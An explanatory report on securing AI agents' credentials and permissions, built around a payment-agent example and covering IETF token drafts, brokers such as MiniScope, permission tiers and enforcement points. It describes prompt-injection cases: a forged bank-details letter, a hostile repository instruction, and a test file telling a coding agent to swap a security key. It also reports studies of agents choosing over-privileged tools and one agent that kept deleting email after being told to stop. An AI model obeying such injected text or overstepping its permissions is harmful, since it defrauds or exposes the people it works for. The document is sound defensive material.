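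Some privileged agents exist to do things that the requester can't, just as a bank teller can open a till that customers can't. Such an agent can't rely on the requester's permissions, so it needs an explicit rule about which requests to accept. For bank-detail changes, the rule might require a request from a named employee in accounts payable. The remedy also fails if Ortiz forwards the fraudulent notice, because she has authority to request the change.

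### What the newer IETF drafts add

Several IETF drafts address parts of these problems. An Internet-Draft is a working document that can change or lapse, so products that support one now may need updates later.

Transaction Tokens protect a request after it enters a company's systems. A single change to Northgate's record might pass through a gateway, a fraud-screening service and the supplier database. In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), the gateway exchanges the incoming access token for a signed token specific to that request. The new token identifies the user and the service that asked for it, and has a unique transaction number. It can also include details of the request, such as the supplier and the new account number.

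Each service passes the token on unchanged. If an attacker controls the fraud-screening service and substitutes another account number, the supplier database can detect the mismatch, provided it compares the number with the token. The transaction number also lets investigators link log entries from different services. But if agent 17 submitted the wrong account number, the token will contain that wrong number.

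NIST presents Transaction Tokens as a way to help ensure that authority narrows as it is delegated. But services must forward the token unmodified, so the narrowing happens only when the token is issued. The tokens last minutes at most, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that an attacker can reuse a copied one unless services track the transaction numbers they have already accepted. The IETF's OAuth working group has reached consensus on the Transaction Tokens draft and plans to submit it in December 2026 to the IETF's steering group, which approves standards.

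The main draft has no required field for an AI agent. A proposed extension, the IETF draft *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), adds an "actor" field for the agent and a "principal" field for the person or system that started it. The token may omit the principal when the agent works independently. Raut (2026) submitted the May version as an individual, so it does not have the backing of a working group.

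The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) group is developing common ways for programs on different platforms to identify themselves to each other. The IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) requires a program to prove that it holds the private key matching its credential, so a copied credential is useless without the key. That document was still a draft in June, and the IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* (2026) was still a draft in March.

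The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant covers access to another organisation's application. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens like the example above.) Normally, when a user connects two applications through OAuth, the company's identity provider has no view of the connection. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, route it through the identity provider that both applications already use for sign-in:

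1. Ortiz signs in to the payment agents' application through the company's identity provider.
2. The application asks the identity provider for a grant addressed to the other organisation's authorization server.
3. The identity provider applies the company's policy and either issues the grant or refuses.
4. The other organisation's server verifies the grant, applies its own policy and issues an access token.

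The company can therefore approve or block the connection centrally, and Ortiz doesn't have to click through a consent screen. The draft allows the application to submit a token for the acting agent but doesn't define how the identity provider should process it. Parecki and colleagues warn that an application could pair a valid user token with an unrelated or less trusted agent's token and so overstate that agent's authority. The grant solves the problem of giving Ortiz access, but not yet that of recording that agent 17 used it. It is still a working-group draft, and its May version expires on 22 November 2026.

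### Within one organisation and across several

South considers current protocols adequate for an agent that uses several tools within one organisation while the user waits. The organisation has one identity provider and consistent policies, and its administrators can set the agent's permissions for each tool. Agent 17 fits this description when it reads an invoice and updates the accounting system for Ortiz.

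Gaps remain even inside one company. The MCP specification covers authorization between an agent's application and the MCP server that offers a tool. If that server must then call the accounting system, it needs another credential, and South says developers often build their own solution for this step. This is a likely place for Ortiz's name to disappear from the record. The standard arrangement is also poorly suited to tasks that continue for days after the user has signed out and to agents that create sub-agents.

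The difficulties increase when agent 17 works outside the company's systems. If it signed in to Northgate's customer portal to confirm the new account number, Northgate could check the signature on its SPIFFE identity document, given the right verification keys. But Northgate cannot inspect the company's hosts, so it would have to trust that the company had checked the program properly. South regards this dependence on controlling the infrastructure as SPIFFE's main limit for agents that work across organisations.

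Northgate must also establish that Ortiz authorised the visit, although its systems may have no record of her. The Identity Assertion grant helps if the portal already accepts sign-ins from the company's identity provider. For longer chains, South describes a method in which each organisation exchanges the previous one's token for its own while preserving the original user's identity. The draft standard for this method, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster et al., 2026), entered the IETF's last call for comments in April and was still a draft in July.

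Identifying an agent is harder still when it contacts an unfamiliar service. MCP has used dynamic client registration, which lets any program register with a server and receive credentials. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer or organisation. Under a proposed alternative, each client would publish its details at a web address that the server can check, which would at least tie the client to whoever controls that address.

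South's assessment is the judgement of identity specialists and did not test deployed systems. The OpenID Foundation develops some of the standards the assessment recommends. The assessment dates from October 2025, and the IETF drafts have advanced since. Its concern about incompatible products still matters to a buyer, because identity vendors have begun selling their own systems for registering and managing agents, and South reports that these work together only to a limited extent. If the company and Northgate choose different systems, agent 17 may need a separate identity in each, and someone will have to match the two identities before the logs can be read together.

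## Issuing credentials only when a task needs them

Once agent 17 has a reliable identity, the accounting system can establish who is calling and for whom, but the company still has to decide how long the agent's access should last. Many agents have standing privilege, which is access that an identity holds even when no task needs it. Agent 17 changes supplier bank details only twice a day, but if its permission never lapses, a thief with its credential can make the same changes at any hour. A just-in-time credential grants only narrow access. A service issues it when a task needs it, and it expires soon after. According to NIST, just-in-time access is not yet universal.

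### One grant from start to finish

Suppose Maria Ortiz asks agent 17 to pay an invoice for €1,240 from Northgate Paper.

1. Agent 17's program connects to the company's policy service and proves its workload identity.
2. The model proposes a payment of €1,240 to Northgate. The program sends this proposal to the policy service, with a token that represents Ortiz.
3. The policy service checks the user, the task and the arguments. Ortiz must have permission to schedule payments, and agent 17 must have permission to act for her. The invoice must be unpaid and must match an order and a delivery. The amount and account number must agree with the company's records.
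4. If every check passes, the authorization server issues a credential that permits this one payment and lasts two minutes. For riskier actions, the company can make a person's approval a condition of issue.
5. Agent 17 sends the payment request with the credential. The payment service verifies the credential, compares it with the request and schedules the payment.
6. The credential expires. To pay another invoice, the agent has to start again at step 2.

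The checks in step 3 are reliable only if the policy service has accurate facts. The service should look up the order itself to confirm that it matches the invoice, because agent 17 could give a false answer if it has been diverted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends that the service also check the timing of the request and the evidence of where the proposal came from. An account number that Ortiz typed deserves more trust than one the model found in an email.

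Developers can't assume that their software already does this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks restrict which tools an agent can use but by default don't authorize each call. Such a framework could give agent 17 the payment tool and then let it pay any amount to anyone.

### How an agent gets its first credential

Agent 17 must prove its identity before it can receive a credential, but it normally needs a credential to do that. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. A master key stored in the agent's settings would let the agent obtain whatever credentials it needs, but the key is itself a long-lived secret, and anyone who copies it can obtain all the short-lived credentials too.

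They separate authentication from authority to act, which a master key combines. The bootstrap identity only authenticates the running program. The program receives authority to act after the policy service has evaluated the user, the policy and the requested call. Agent 17's workload identity can serve as the bootstrap identity because the agent needs no stored password to obtain it.

This works only if the bootstrap identity grants no access by itself. The company can test this by presenting agent 17's identity document to the accounting system without any other credential. The system should refuse to show or change any record. If an administrator has given the identity direct access for convenience, the agent has standing privilege again.

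Surapani and colleagues list identity checks outside controlled infrastructure as an open problem. An employee's laptop, for example, may have no trustworthy platform to verify a program's identity, so the program's first credential often comes from the employee's own sign-in.

### Four ways to supply the access

| Design | What the agent holds | What a thief gains by copying it | Where it fits best |
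|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | A token for the service | Everything the token permits, until it expires | Services that accept OAuth tokens |
| Broker | A session token for the broker | Access through the broker, within the session's permissions | Older services that accept only API keys |
| Temporary rise in privilege | Its usual credential | The extra permissions while the rise lasts, and the usual ones afterwards | Systems that control access by role |
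| Single-transaction credential | Permission for one described operation | At most that operation | Payments and other risky write actions |

The short-lived token is the simplest design because the agent calls the service directly. However, the agent's program handles the token, which may end up in a log file or in the text the model reads.

A broker avoids this by keeping the secret and making the call itself. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent submits its plan, and the broker works out which permissions the plan needs and asks the user for any that are missing. The agent then receives a session token, which it attaches to each tool call. The broker intercepts the call, checks it against the session's permissions, substitutes the user's real credential and forwards the call to the service. The agent never holds the real credential, so it has none to use if it submits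 a harmless plan and then attempts something else.

Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however cleverly it reasons. That is true if the agent has no way to use the credential. When a broker holds the credential and uses it on the agent's behalf, the agent never sees it but can still cause the broker to use it, so the protection depends on the broker's checks. The broker is also a valuable target because it stores credentials for many services.

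An administrator or policy service can temporarily raise an agent's access by adding a permission to its existing identity and removing it later. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that the Model Context Protocol recommends a related approach of starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. Raising an existing identity's access is risky because every program using that identity gains the permission. If all 50 payment agents shared a login, raising access for agent 17 would also raise it for the other 49. The permission must also be removed reliably, so automatic expiry is safer than a reminder to an administrator.

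A credential for one transaction gives the tightest control. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a research system that combines such a credential with a broker. The user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the secret executes only the operation that matches. In the payment fleet, if the account number changed after approval, the operation would no longer match and the custodian would refuse it. Each operation needs its own grant, which is reasonable for a payment but wasteful for reading 300 invoices.

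### Narrowing the permission and binding it to its holder

Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for a single-transaction credential. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, explain that a scope is adequate for read access to a profile but not for a transfer of €45 to a particular merchant. Their extension, usually shortened to RAR, adds a structured description of the permission. For the Northgate invoice, it could look like this:

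```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "locations": ["https://accounting.company.example/payments"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1240.00" },
  "creditorName": "Northgate Paper",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" }
}
```

The authorization server must reject a description with an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value. The payment service must then enforce the details, because the narrow description gives no protection if the service accepts the token but ignores the amount.

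Under the standard, a description that lists several actions and several kinds of data permits every combination of them. A request to "read" and "update" both "invoices" and "bank details" therefore covers four permissions, including permission to update bank details. An administrator who wants agent 17 to update invoices but only read bank details has to write two descriptions.

RAR also has no standard method for deciding whether one permission is narrower than another, because each service defines its own fields. A company can write such a comparison for its own payment service, but it can't expect the same code to work with a supplier's system. Surapani and colleagues say there is also no widely adopted vocabulary for the purpose of a task. A company therefore has to design its own set of checks to enforce a rule such as "pay only for goods we received".

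RAR limits what a token can do, but anyone who copies the token can still use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies a way to bind a token to its holder. Agent 17's program has a public key and a matching private key, which it never sends. When the program asks for a token, it signs the request with the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. For every later request, the program signs a fresh proof containing the request's type and web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The payment service rejects the token unless the proof matches. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce that proof without the private key.

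Even with DPoP, hostile code running inside agent 17's program can make the program sign proofs without extracting the key. The code could also prepare proofs with future timestamps and send them elsewhere for later use, unless the server requires each proof to include an unpredictable value it has just supplied. The proof also covers only the request's type and web address, not the amount or the payee. DPoP and RAR therefore work well together, with DPoP restricting who can use the token and RAR restricting what it can pay for.

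### How much exposure a short lifetime removes

Suppose a credential lasts for a time T and a thief copies it at a random moment. The time left is equally likely to be anything between zero and T, so on average it is

T / 2.

An organisation that discovers the theft will cancel the credential early. If it does so after a time D, where D is shorter than T, the average exposure falls to

D − D² / 2T.

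The last column below uses a D of 12 days.

| Lifetime | Average exposure if nobody notices | Average exposure if the company cancels after 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 11.2 days |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Replacing a 90-day key with a 10-minute token reduces the average exposure by a factor of 12,960 if nobody notices the theft, and by about 3,200 if the company cancels the key 12 days after the theft. These figures come from arithmetic alone and assume that leaks happen at random moments, which they often don't. A token in an old log file has probably expired, but malware on agent 17's host can copy each token as it arrives, so the attacker can use it for the full ten minutes.

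A program that sends ten requests a second can make 3,000 in five minutes, so a short-lived token with a broad scope can still allow serious damage. A short lifetime gives much better protection when the token permits only one payment to one supplier.

The gain disappears if the thief can request new tokens. OAuth clients often hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. This is useful because, as South points out, a long task may outlast its first access token. But if a thief copies a refresh token that lasts 90 days, the average exposure is 45 days again, however short the access tokens are. The gain also disappears if the thief controls agent 17's host and can use its workload identity to request credentials. The policy service can then limit the damage only by refusing requests that don't match a genuine task.

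A short lifetime also does little to protect against a diverted agent. If agent 17 holds a 10-minute token for each of its two daily bank-detail changes, it has that permission for 20 minutes of an eight-hour day, or about 4% of the time. Somebody who breaks in at a random moment will probably find no token. But a fraudulent letter about new bank details arrives as part of the task for which agent 17 requests the token, so the agent will hold a valid credential when it follows the false instruction.

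Checking the arguments can help here only if there is something to compare them with. The policy service can compare the account number in a payment with the supplier's record. It can't check a change to the record this way, because the new number is supposed to be different. For that, the company needs confirmation from outside the agent's workflow, such as a call to Northgate on a phone number it already had.

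An agent can also keep access it no longer needs after it completes a task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between whether a call is correctly authorised when it is made and whether the credential follows least privilege over its whole life. If agent 17 pays Northgate in two seconds with a one-hour token, the payment is properly authorised, but the agent holds an unneeded permission for the next 59 minutes and 58 seconds.

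### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Customers of Drift, an AI chat product from the sales-software company Salesloft, can connect it to Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google report (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how an intruder used stolen Drift OAuth tokens to enter customers' Salesforce systems. The misuse began by 8 August 2025 and continued until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift access and refresh tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse.

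The intruder exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. One of the queries that Google published requested up to 10,000 support cases at once. Limiting the number of calls would not have stopped a query like that, and a 10-minute token would have lasted long enough to run it. A temporary credential can also lead a thief to permanent ones if employees or customers have pasted passwords into support cases.

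On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The intruder could reach only the accounts that organisations had connected to Drift, which is evidence for limiting how much a token covers.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though Google's own report gives no victim count. Customers also had little warning. Krebs on Security (2025) noted that Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked them to reconnect Drift to invalidate their tokens, but didn't mention that the tokens had been stolen.

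According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm alert, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. If they took the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later.

Ten-minute access tokens would have expired long before August. But The Hacker News reported that the thieves also had refresh tokens, which they could have exchanged for new access tokens. DPoP might have blocked the thieves if Salesloft had kept the private keys out of their reach. Google advised Salesforce customers to set session timeouts, which limit how long a compromised session lasts. These conclusions are untested inferences from how the credentials work, and the published accounts don't compare customers who had short timeouts with those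 who didn't.

The case is also only partly about AI agents, because the intruder used the chatbot's credentials directly and did not need to mislead its model. Payment agents with stored OAuth tokens would be vulnerable to the same kind of theft.

### What the MiniScope tests measured

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with ten widely used applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They had language models write realistic requests because they had no suitable data from real users. Some requests needed one operation, and others needed several across different applications.

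MiniScope chooses permissions by solving a small optimisation problem. Let xᵥ be 1 if it grants permission v and 0 if it doesn't, and let cᵥ be the number of operations that v allows. MiniScope minimises

Σᵥ cᵥxᵥ

subject to the condition that at least one granted permission covers each call in the agent's plan. If a plan requires reading invoices, and either "invoice reader" (4 operations) or "finance user" (20 operations) would allow it, MiniScope grants "invoice reader". Counting operations is a crude measure of risk, however, because deleting a record counts the same as reading one. Developers can substitute other costs.

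MiniScope added little delay. A request across several applications took 4.91 seconds with no access control and 5.23 seconds with it. Zhu and colleagues put the overhead at 1–6% in their abstract and 1–7% in their introduction. These figures exclude the time a person spends answering permission requests, which may be far longer than the computation. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

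The researchers also tested language models in place of MiniScope for choosing permissions. With GPT-5, the multi-application requests took 20.50 seconds and cost about 6 cents more each. GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's on those requests, and the choices of Qwen 3, an open model, allowed 2.19 times as many. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the comparison still favours a fixed calculation because it is faster and gives the same answer every time.

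These experiments measured speed, permission size and the number of confirmations. They didn't include attacks, so the security benefit is inferred from the design. If every call passes through the broker, no call can exceed the permissions in force. The paper gives the example of an email that tells the agent to reply and then delete the email. Deletion needs a broader permission, so the user sees an unexpected request and can refuse. MiniScope doesn't claim to stop an attack that stays within an existing permission. For example, an agent allowed to send messages could still send one to the wrong person.

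### When automatic grants are too broad

MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given and finds the smallest set of permissions that fits it, so if the plan uses a needlessly powerful tool, the permissions will be too broad. Agents seem to choose such tools often. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. A policy service should therefore compare the plan with the task, and refuse agent 17 a tool for editing suppliers when it only has to look one up.

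There may not be a single smallest grant either. Suppose one permission lets agent 17 read every invoice from Northgate, and another lets it read today's invoices from all suppliers. Either is enough to read Northgate's latest invoice, but neither contains the other, so someone has to decide which extra access matters less. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether its solution is unique.

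Commercial products have also requested too much access. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six configurations with more access than their listed tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions for 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and it could modify and delete email although its listed tools only read it. The companies may have changed these settings since the paper appeared in December 2025. Unlike most of the evidence on just-in-time access, the study measured deployed products, but it did not show that the excess permissions caused harm.

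Convenience features can gradually restore an agent's standing privilege. MiniScope, for example, offers an "Always allow" button that makes a permission last across all future sessions, so permissions accumulate as the user clicks it. Automatic policies can also expand access over time. If a rule lets agent 17 obtain a credential for any tool on its list, adding a tool to the list widens the agent's access without any change to its code. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new review whenever someone adds a tool or changes its definition.

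Many narrow grants can also add up to a large one. A hundred payments of €1,240 may drain an account even if each passes its checks. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of cumulative limits among the main unsolved problems. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that tracks each session's history and budget. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time. Suppose agent 17 has spent €9,000 of a €10,000 limit and submits two payments of €800 at once. If the policy service checks both before recording either, it will approve both, bringing the total to €10,600.

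### Delay and outages

The delay should be tolerable for the payment fleet. If each grant takes a fifth of a second (an invented but plausible figure), the grants for agent 17's 40 daily write actions would add eight seconds a day. A separate grant for each of its 400 tool calls would add only 80 seconds to an eight-hour day. The delay would matter much more for an agent that makes hundreds of calls a minute, but such an agent could reuse one token for a batch of similar reads.

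An outage is a bigger concern, because agents that depend on new credentials stop working when none can be issued. The MiniScope evaluation didn't test this. A one-hour outage would delay about 250 of the payment fleet's 2,000 daily write actions. Agents with 10-minute tokens could keep working for five minutes on average. Tokens that last longer would let agents work through a longer outage, but would also give a thief more time to use a stolen token.

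The company can make this choice separately for each kind of action. One-hour tokens for reading invoices would keep most of the matching work going during a short outage, while payments and bank-detail changes wait. Suppliers can usually wait an hour for their money. If some payments can't wait, the company could keep an emergency credential, but should store it outside the agents' reach and raise an alert whenever someone uses it. Letting every request through when the issuing service fails would be much worse, because an attacker could then remove the control by overloading the service.

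Interruptions also make it unclear what has already happened. Agent 17 might send a payment and lose its connection before the reply arrives. Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, and a fresh credential would make the second payment look as valid as the first. The policy service should attach the same payment number to both attempts, and the payment service should refuse any number it has already processed.

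## Sorting actions into permission tiers

A credential that lasts two minutes limits how long agent 17 can act, but the company still has to sort the agent's actions into three permission tiers: those it may take without asking, those it must ask about first, and those it may never take.

### Assigning an action to a tier

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, classifies agents' tools by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the action affects other people, money or the physical world. For a company, the type of action matters mainly because some actions do more harm than others and some are hard to undo. That gives four criteria: reversibility, size of harm, sensitivity of data and effect on outsiders. The company can apply them as follows:

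1. List the agent's actions rather than its tools, because one accounting tool might both add a note and change an account number.
2. For each action, ask whether the company could undo it, how much it could lose before somebody noticed, how sensitive the data are, and whether anyone outside the company would feel the effect.
3. Choose "never" if none of the agent's tasks needs the action, or if the company couldn't recover from a mistake.
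4. Choose "ask first" if any one of the four answers is serious. An average would hide one serious answer among three mild ones.
5. Let the remaining actions run.
6. If one rule doesn't suit every case, divide the action by its arguments, such as the field it edits or the amount it pays.
7. Make "ask first" the default for any action without a rule, and apply the strictest rule when several match. Yan's prototype does both.

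For the supplier-payment agents, the results might look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm | Data | Effect on outsiders | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | Small, unless the contents leak | Prices, account number | None | Run |
| Draft a payment | Yes, by deleting the draft | None until release | Amount, account number | None until release | Run |
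| Edit a record | Usually, from the change history | A wrong payment | Orders and deliveries | Sometimes | Run for notes; ask for prices and quantities |
| Change bank details | The record, yes; payments already sent, often not | Every payment until somebody notices | Account number | The supplier goes unpaid | Ask first |
| Delete the ledger | Only from a backup | Loss of the financial records | All accounts | Suppliers, auditors, tax authorities | Never |

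Drafting a payment is safe only if a separate step releases the money. If the accounting system automatically pays every draft overnight, drafting has the same effect as paying, and the company should put both in the same tier.

The company should also make sure that none of the agents' credentials can delete the ledger, so that a deletion would fail even if somebody wrote the "never" rule incorrectly.

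With these tiers, people would review the fleet's 100 daily changes to bank details and any price and quantity edits, instead of all 2,000 write actions.

### When reading is risky and writing is safe

Agents need limits on what they read as well as what they write, because some data is confidential. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests weighting permissions by how much they can change, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. These weights deliberately leave out confidentiality, so reading the payroll file scores the same as reading a public price list.

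The proposal handles confidentiality separately, using a rule from Meta called the Agents Rule of Two. In one session, an agent may have any two of the following, but not all three:

- content from an untrusted source
- sensitive data
- a way to send information out or change something

The GitHub attack mentioned earlier combined all three. An instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The user's access token covered every repository, so checking only each call's permissions would not have caught the attack. The proposed design keeps the record of what an agent has read until the session ends, because the information stays in the model's context after the permission to read it expires.

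Agent 17's normal work would break this rule, because it reads emailed invoices, which are untrusted, sees suppliers' account numbers, which are sensitive, and updates the accounting system. The company could divide the work between two agents. One would read the email and pass on only fixed fields, such as the invoice number and amount. The other would draft the payment without seeing the email. A fraudster could still supply a false amount, but could no longer pass a hidden instruction to the agent that drafts payments.

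Some calls that look like reads also send information. If agent 17 searches the web for a supplier's account number, the search company receives that number. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) doesn't automatically authorise informational actions, since they may disclose data or consume resources.

Many write actions are harmless. Agent 17 might label an invoice "matched", save a draft or move an email to a folder, and anyone could reverse these changes in seconds. Asking a person to approve them would add work without protecting much.

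### Why the rules belong outside the prompt

Describing permission tiers in the agent's instructions is the simplest way to introduce them, but it doesn't enforce them. An instruction influences what the model proposes, but it can't stop the program from carrying out the proposal. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop.

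An enforcement point is a component outside the model that every tool call passes through and that can allow, hold or block the call. If an agent tries to delete a ledger and a "never" rule covers that action, the enforcement point blocks the call regardless of the agent's reasoning.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test mentioned earlier of how well models limit themselves. Six of the 11 models often chose over-privileged tools. In each of the 544 scenarios, the model had a task and six simulated tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. For example, an agent asked to update the manager listed for an employee could use the normal HR form or write directly to the database and bypass the checks.

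The researchers made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, with messages such as a connection error. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures made over-privileged choices more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after a single lower-privilege tool failed in 13 and after two failed in 35.

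General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this problem worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models, adding an instruction to prefer minimum permissions, a label showing each tool's power, or both. The original measure stops counting once a model has tried every lower-privilege tool, even though retrying any of them would have worked, so they also counted every use of a powerful tool.

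| Model | Powerful tool used too early: no help | Too early: instruction and labels | Powerful tool used at any point: no help | At any point: instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 1.7% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

The instruction and labels are easy to add and clearly worth having, but even with both, Qwen3.5 used an unnecessarily powerful tool in about two out of five scenarios. Claude's figures were low, but it often stopped and reported the errors instead of trying again, and with no help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

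These percentages come from tests with artificial failures and aren't rates for everyday work. Without those failures, the two Qwen3 models that Parkinson and colleagues ran on their own computer used powerful tools in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. The results also depend on the set-up. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the second. Newer models may do better, but a company would still need an enforcement point for actions where even one mistake would be unacceptable.

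An enforcement point must be able to block a call before it runs; recording calls is not enough. The services behind it must refuse requests that arrive by any other route, and the agent must have no way to edit the rules.

An agent's authority can also change between approval and execution. In an example from Shajari, a trading agent receives authorization for an order, but while the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. A check made only at the time of approval would let the old order through. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a version number, and a final check next to the trading system rejects any order with an outdated number. In tests with a simulated broker, the check rejected such orders. The payment company could also recheck queued payments just before release.

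### Fixed rules and rules made for each task

An enforcement point needs rules that software can check. These rules can refer to tools and their arguments, the current task, or an action's consequences.

| Type of rule | Example for agent 17 | Who or what writes it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, on tools and arguments | Draft payments only up to €5,000 | An administrator, sometimes with a model's help | A harmful call can stay within the limits |
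| Derived from the task | For this request, read Northgate's invoices and draft one payment | A model, from trusted information | The model may predict too many permissions or too few |
| Based on consequences | Ask before spending money | The user or the organisation | Someone may mislabel a tool or choose a vague rule |

*Progent* (2025) describes a system of the first type. Its rules refer to the names and arguments of tools, and ordinary code checks each call against them, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer. A language model can draft the rules and update them as the task develops. That could let a diverted model widen its own permissions, so Progent tests whether each update is an expansion or a narrowing. If O is the old set of rules and N the new set, the update is an expansion when there is some call c such that

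N allows c and O refuses c.

Progent searches for such a call with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. If agent 17's limit changed from €5,000 to €10,000, Progent would detect the expansion because a €7,000 payment would be allowed under the new limit but not the old one. Zhou and Zhang report that Progent requires approval for changes of this kind. Progent's developers evaluated it on AgentDojo and ASB, two standard sets of tests for agents, and connected it to existing agent frameworks.

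Conseca, the system in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), writes a new policy for each task. A model bases the policy on the user's request, the tools' documentation and information that the developer has marked as trusted. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy. If the code refuses an action, it returns a reason, so the agent can propose something else or ask the user. According to Zhou and Zhang, Conseca depends mainly on the quality of the trusted information. For example, if a supplier's email counted as trusted, a fraudster could use it to influence the policy.

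In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) take a similar approach with CapScope, which they built for agents that write and repair software. In their example, a developer asks an agent to fix some failing tests. An attacker has altered one test so that it prints an official-looking message telling the agent to replace a security key with one the attacker knows. The agent would only have to edit an ordinary source file, so a general ban on dangerous commands wouldn't catch the change.

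CapScope handles the request in four steps:

1. Before the agent opens any file, a model sees the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a fixed limit for the whole task.
3. When the main agent delegates work, it asks for permissions for the sub-agent. CapScope grants those that fall within the limit and drops the rest.
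4. CapScope checks each call against the permissions of the particular agent that made it.

The sub-agent that runs the tests therefore sees the attacker's message but can't edit the file. A second sub-agent can edit files but doesn't receive the test output. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow both reading the test output and editing files. Agent 17 and the sub-agent that read Northgate's letter were separated in the same way.

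Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three other permission systems, measuring both the harm prevented and the work completed. They used five repair tasks and hid instructions in five kinds of places, including documentation, source files and test output. They ran each combination three times, which made 75 runs per system. The injected action took place in 3 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 with the alternatives. CapScope completed 68 repairs, and the alternatives completed between 68 and 72.

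That is a large reduction in successful attacks for a small loss of work, although five programming tasks are a narrow basis for conclusions about accounting. CapScope's developers acknowledge that an attacker can still misuse any permission the agent legitimately holds, and that a permitted command can run hostile code from the project. They also acknowledge that CapScope doesn't protect confidential data, because its read limits apply to the file-reading tool and not to every command that can display a file.

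*AgentCap* (2026) reports a scenario in which the agent received only the four permissions it needed out of eight. In another, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and still completed the intended work. A comparison system that limited only the lifetime of permissions and the number of calls let eight calls through before its budget ran out. Short lifetimes and call limits therefore don't replace checking what a call does. The developers designed these small scenarios to test particular features, so the perfect scores don't predict performance against a determined attacker.

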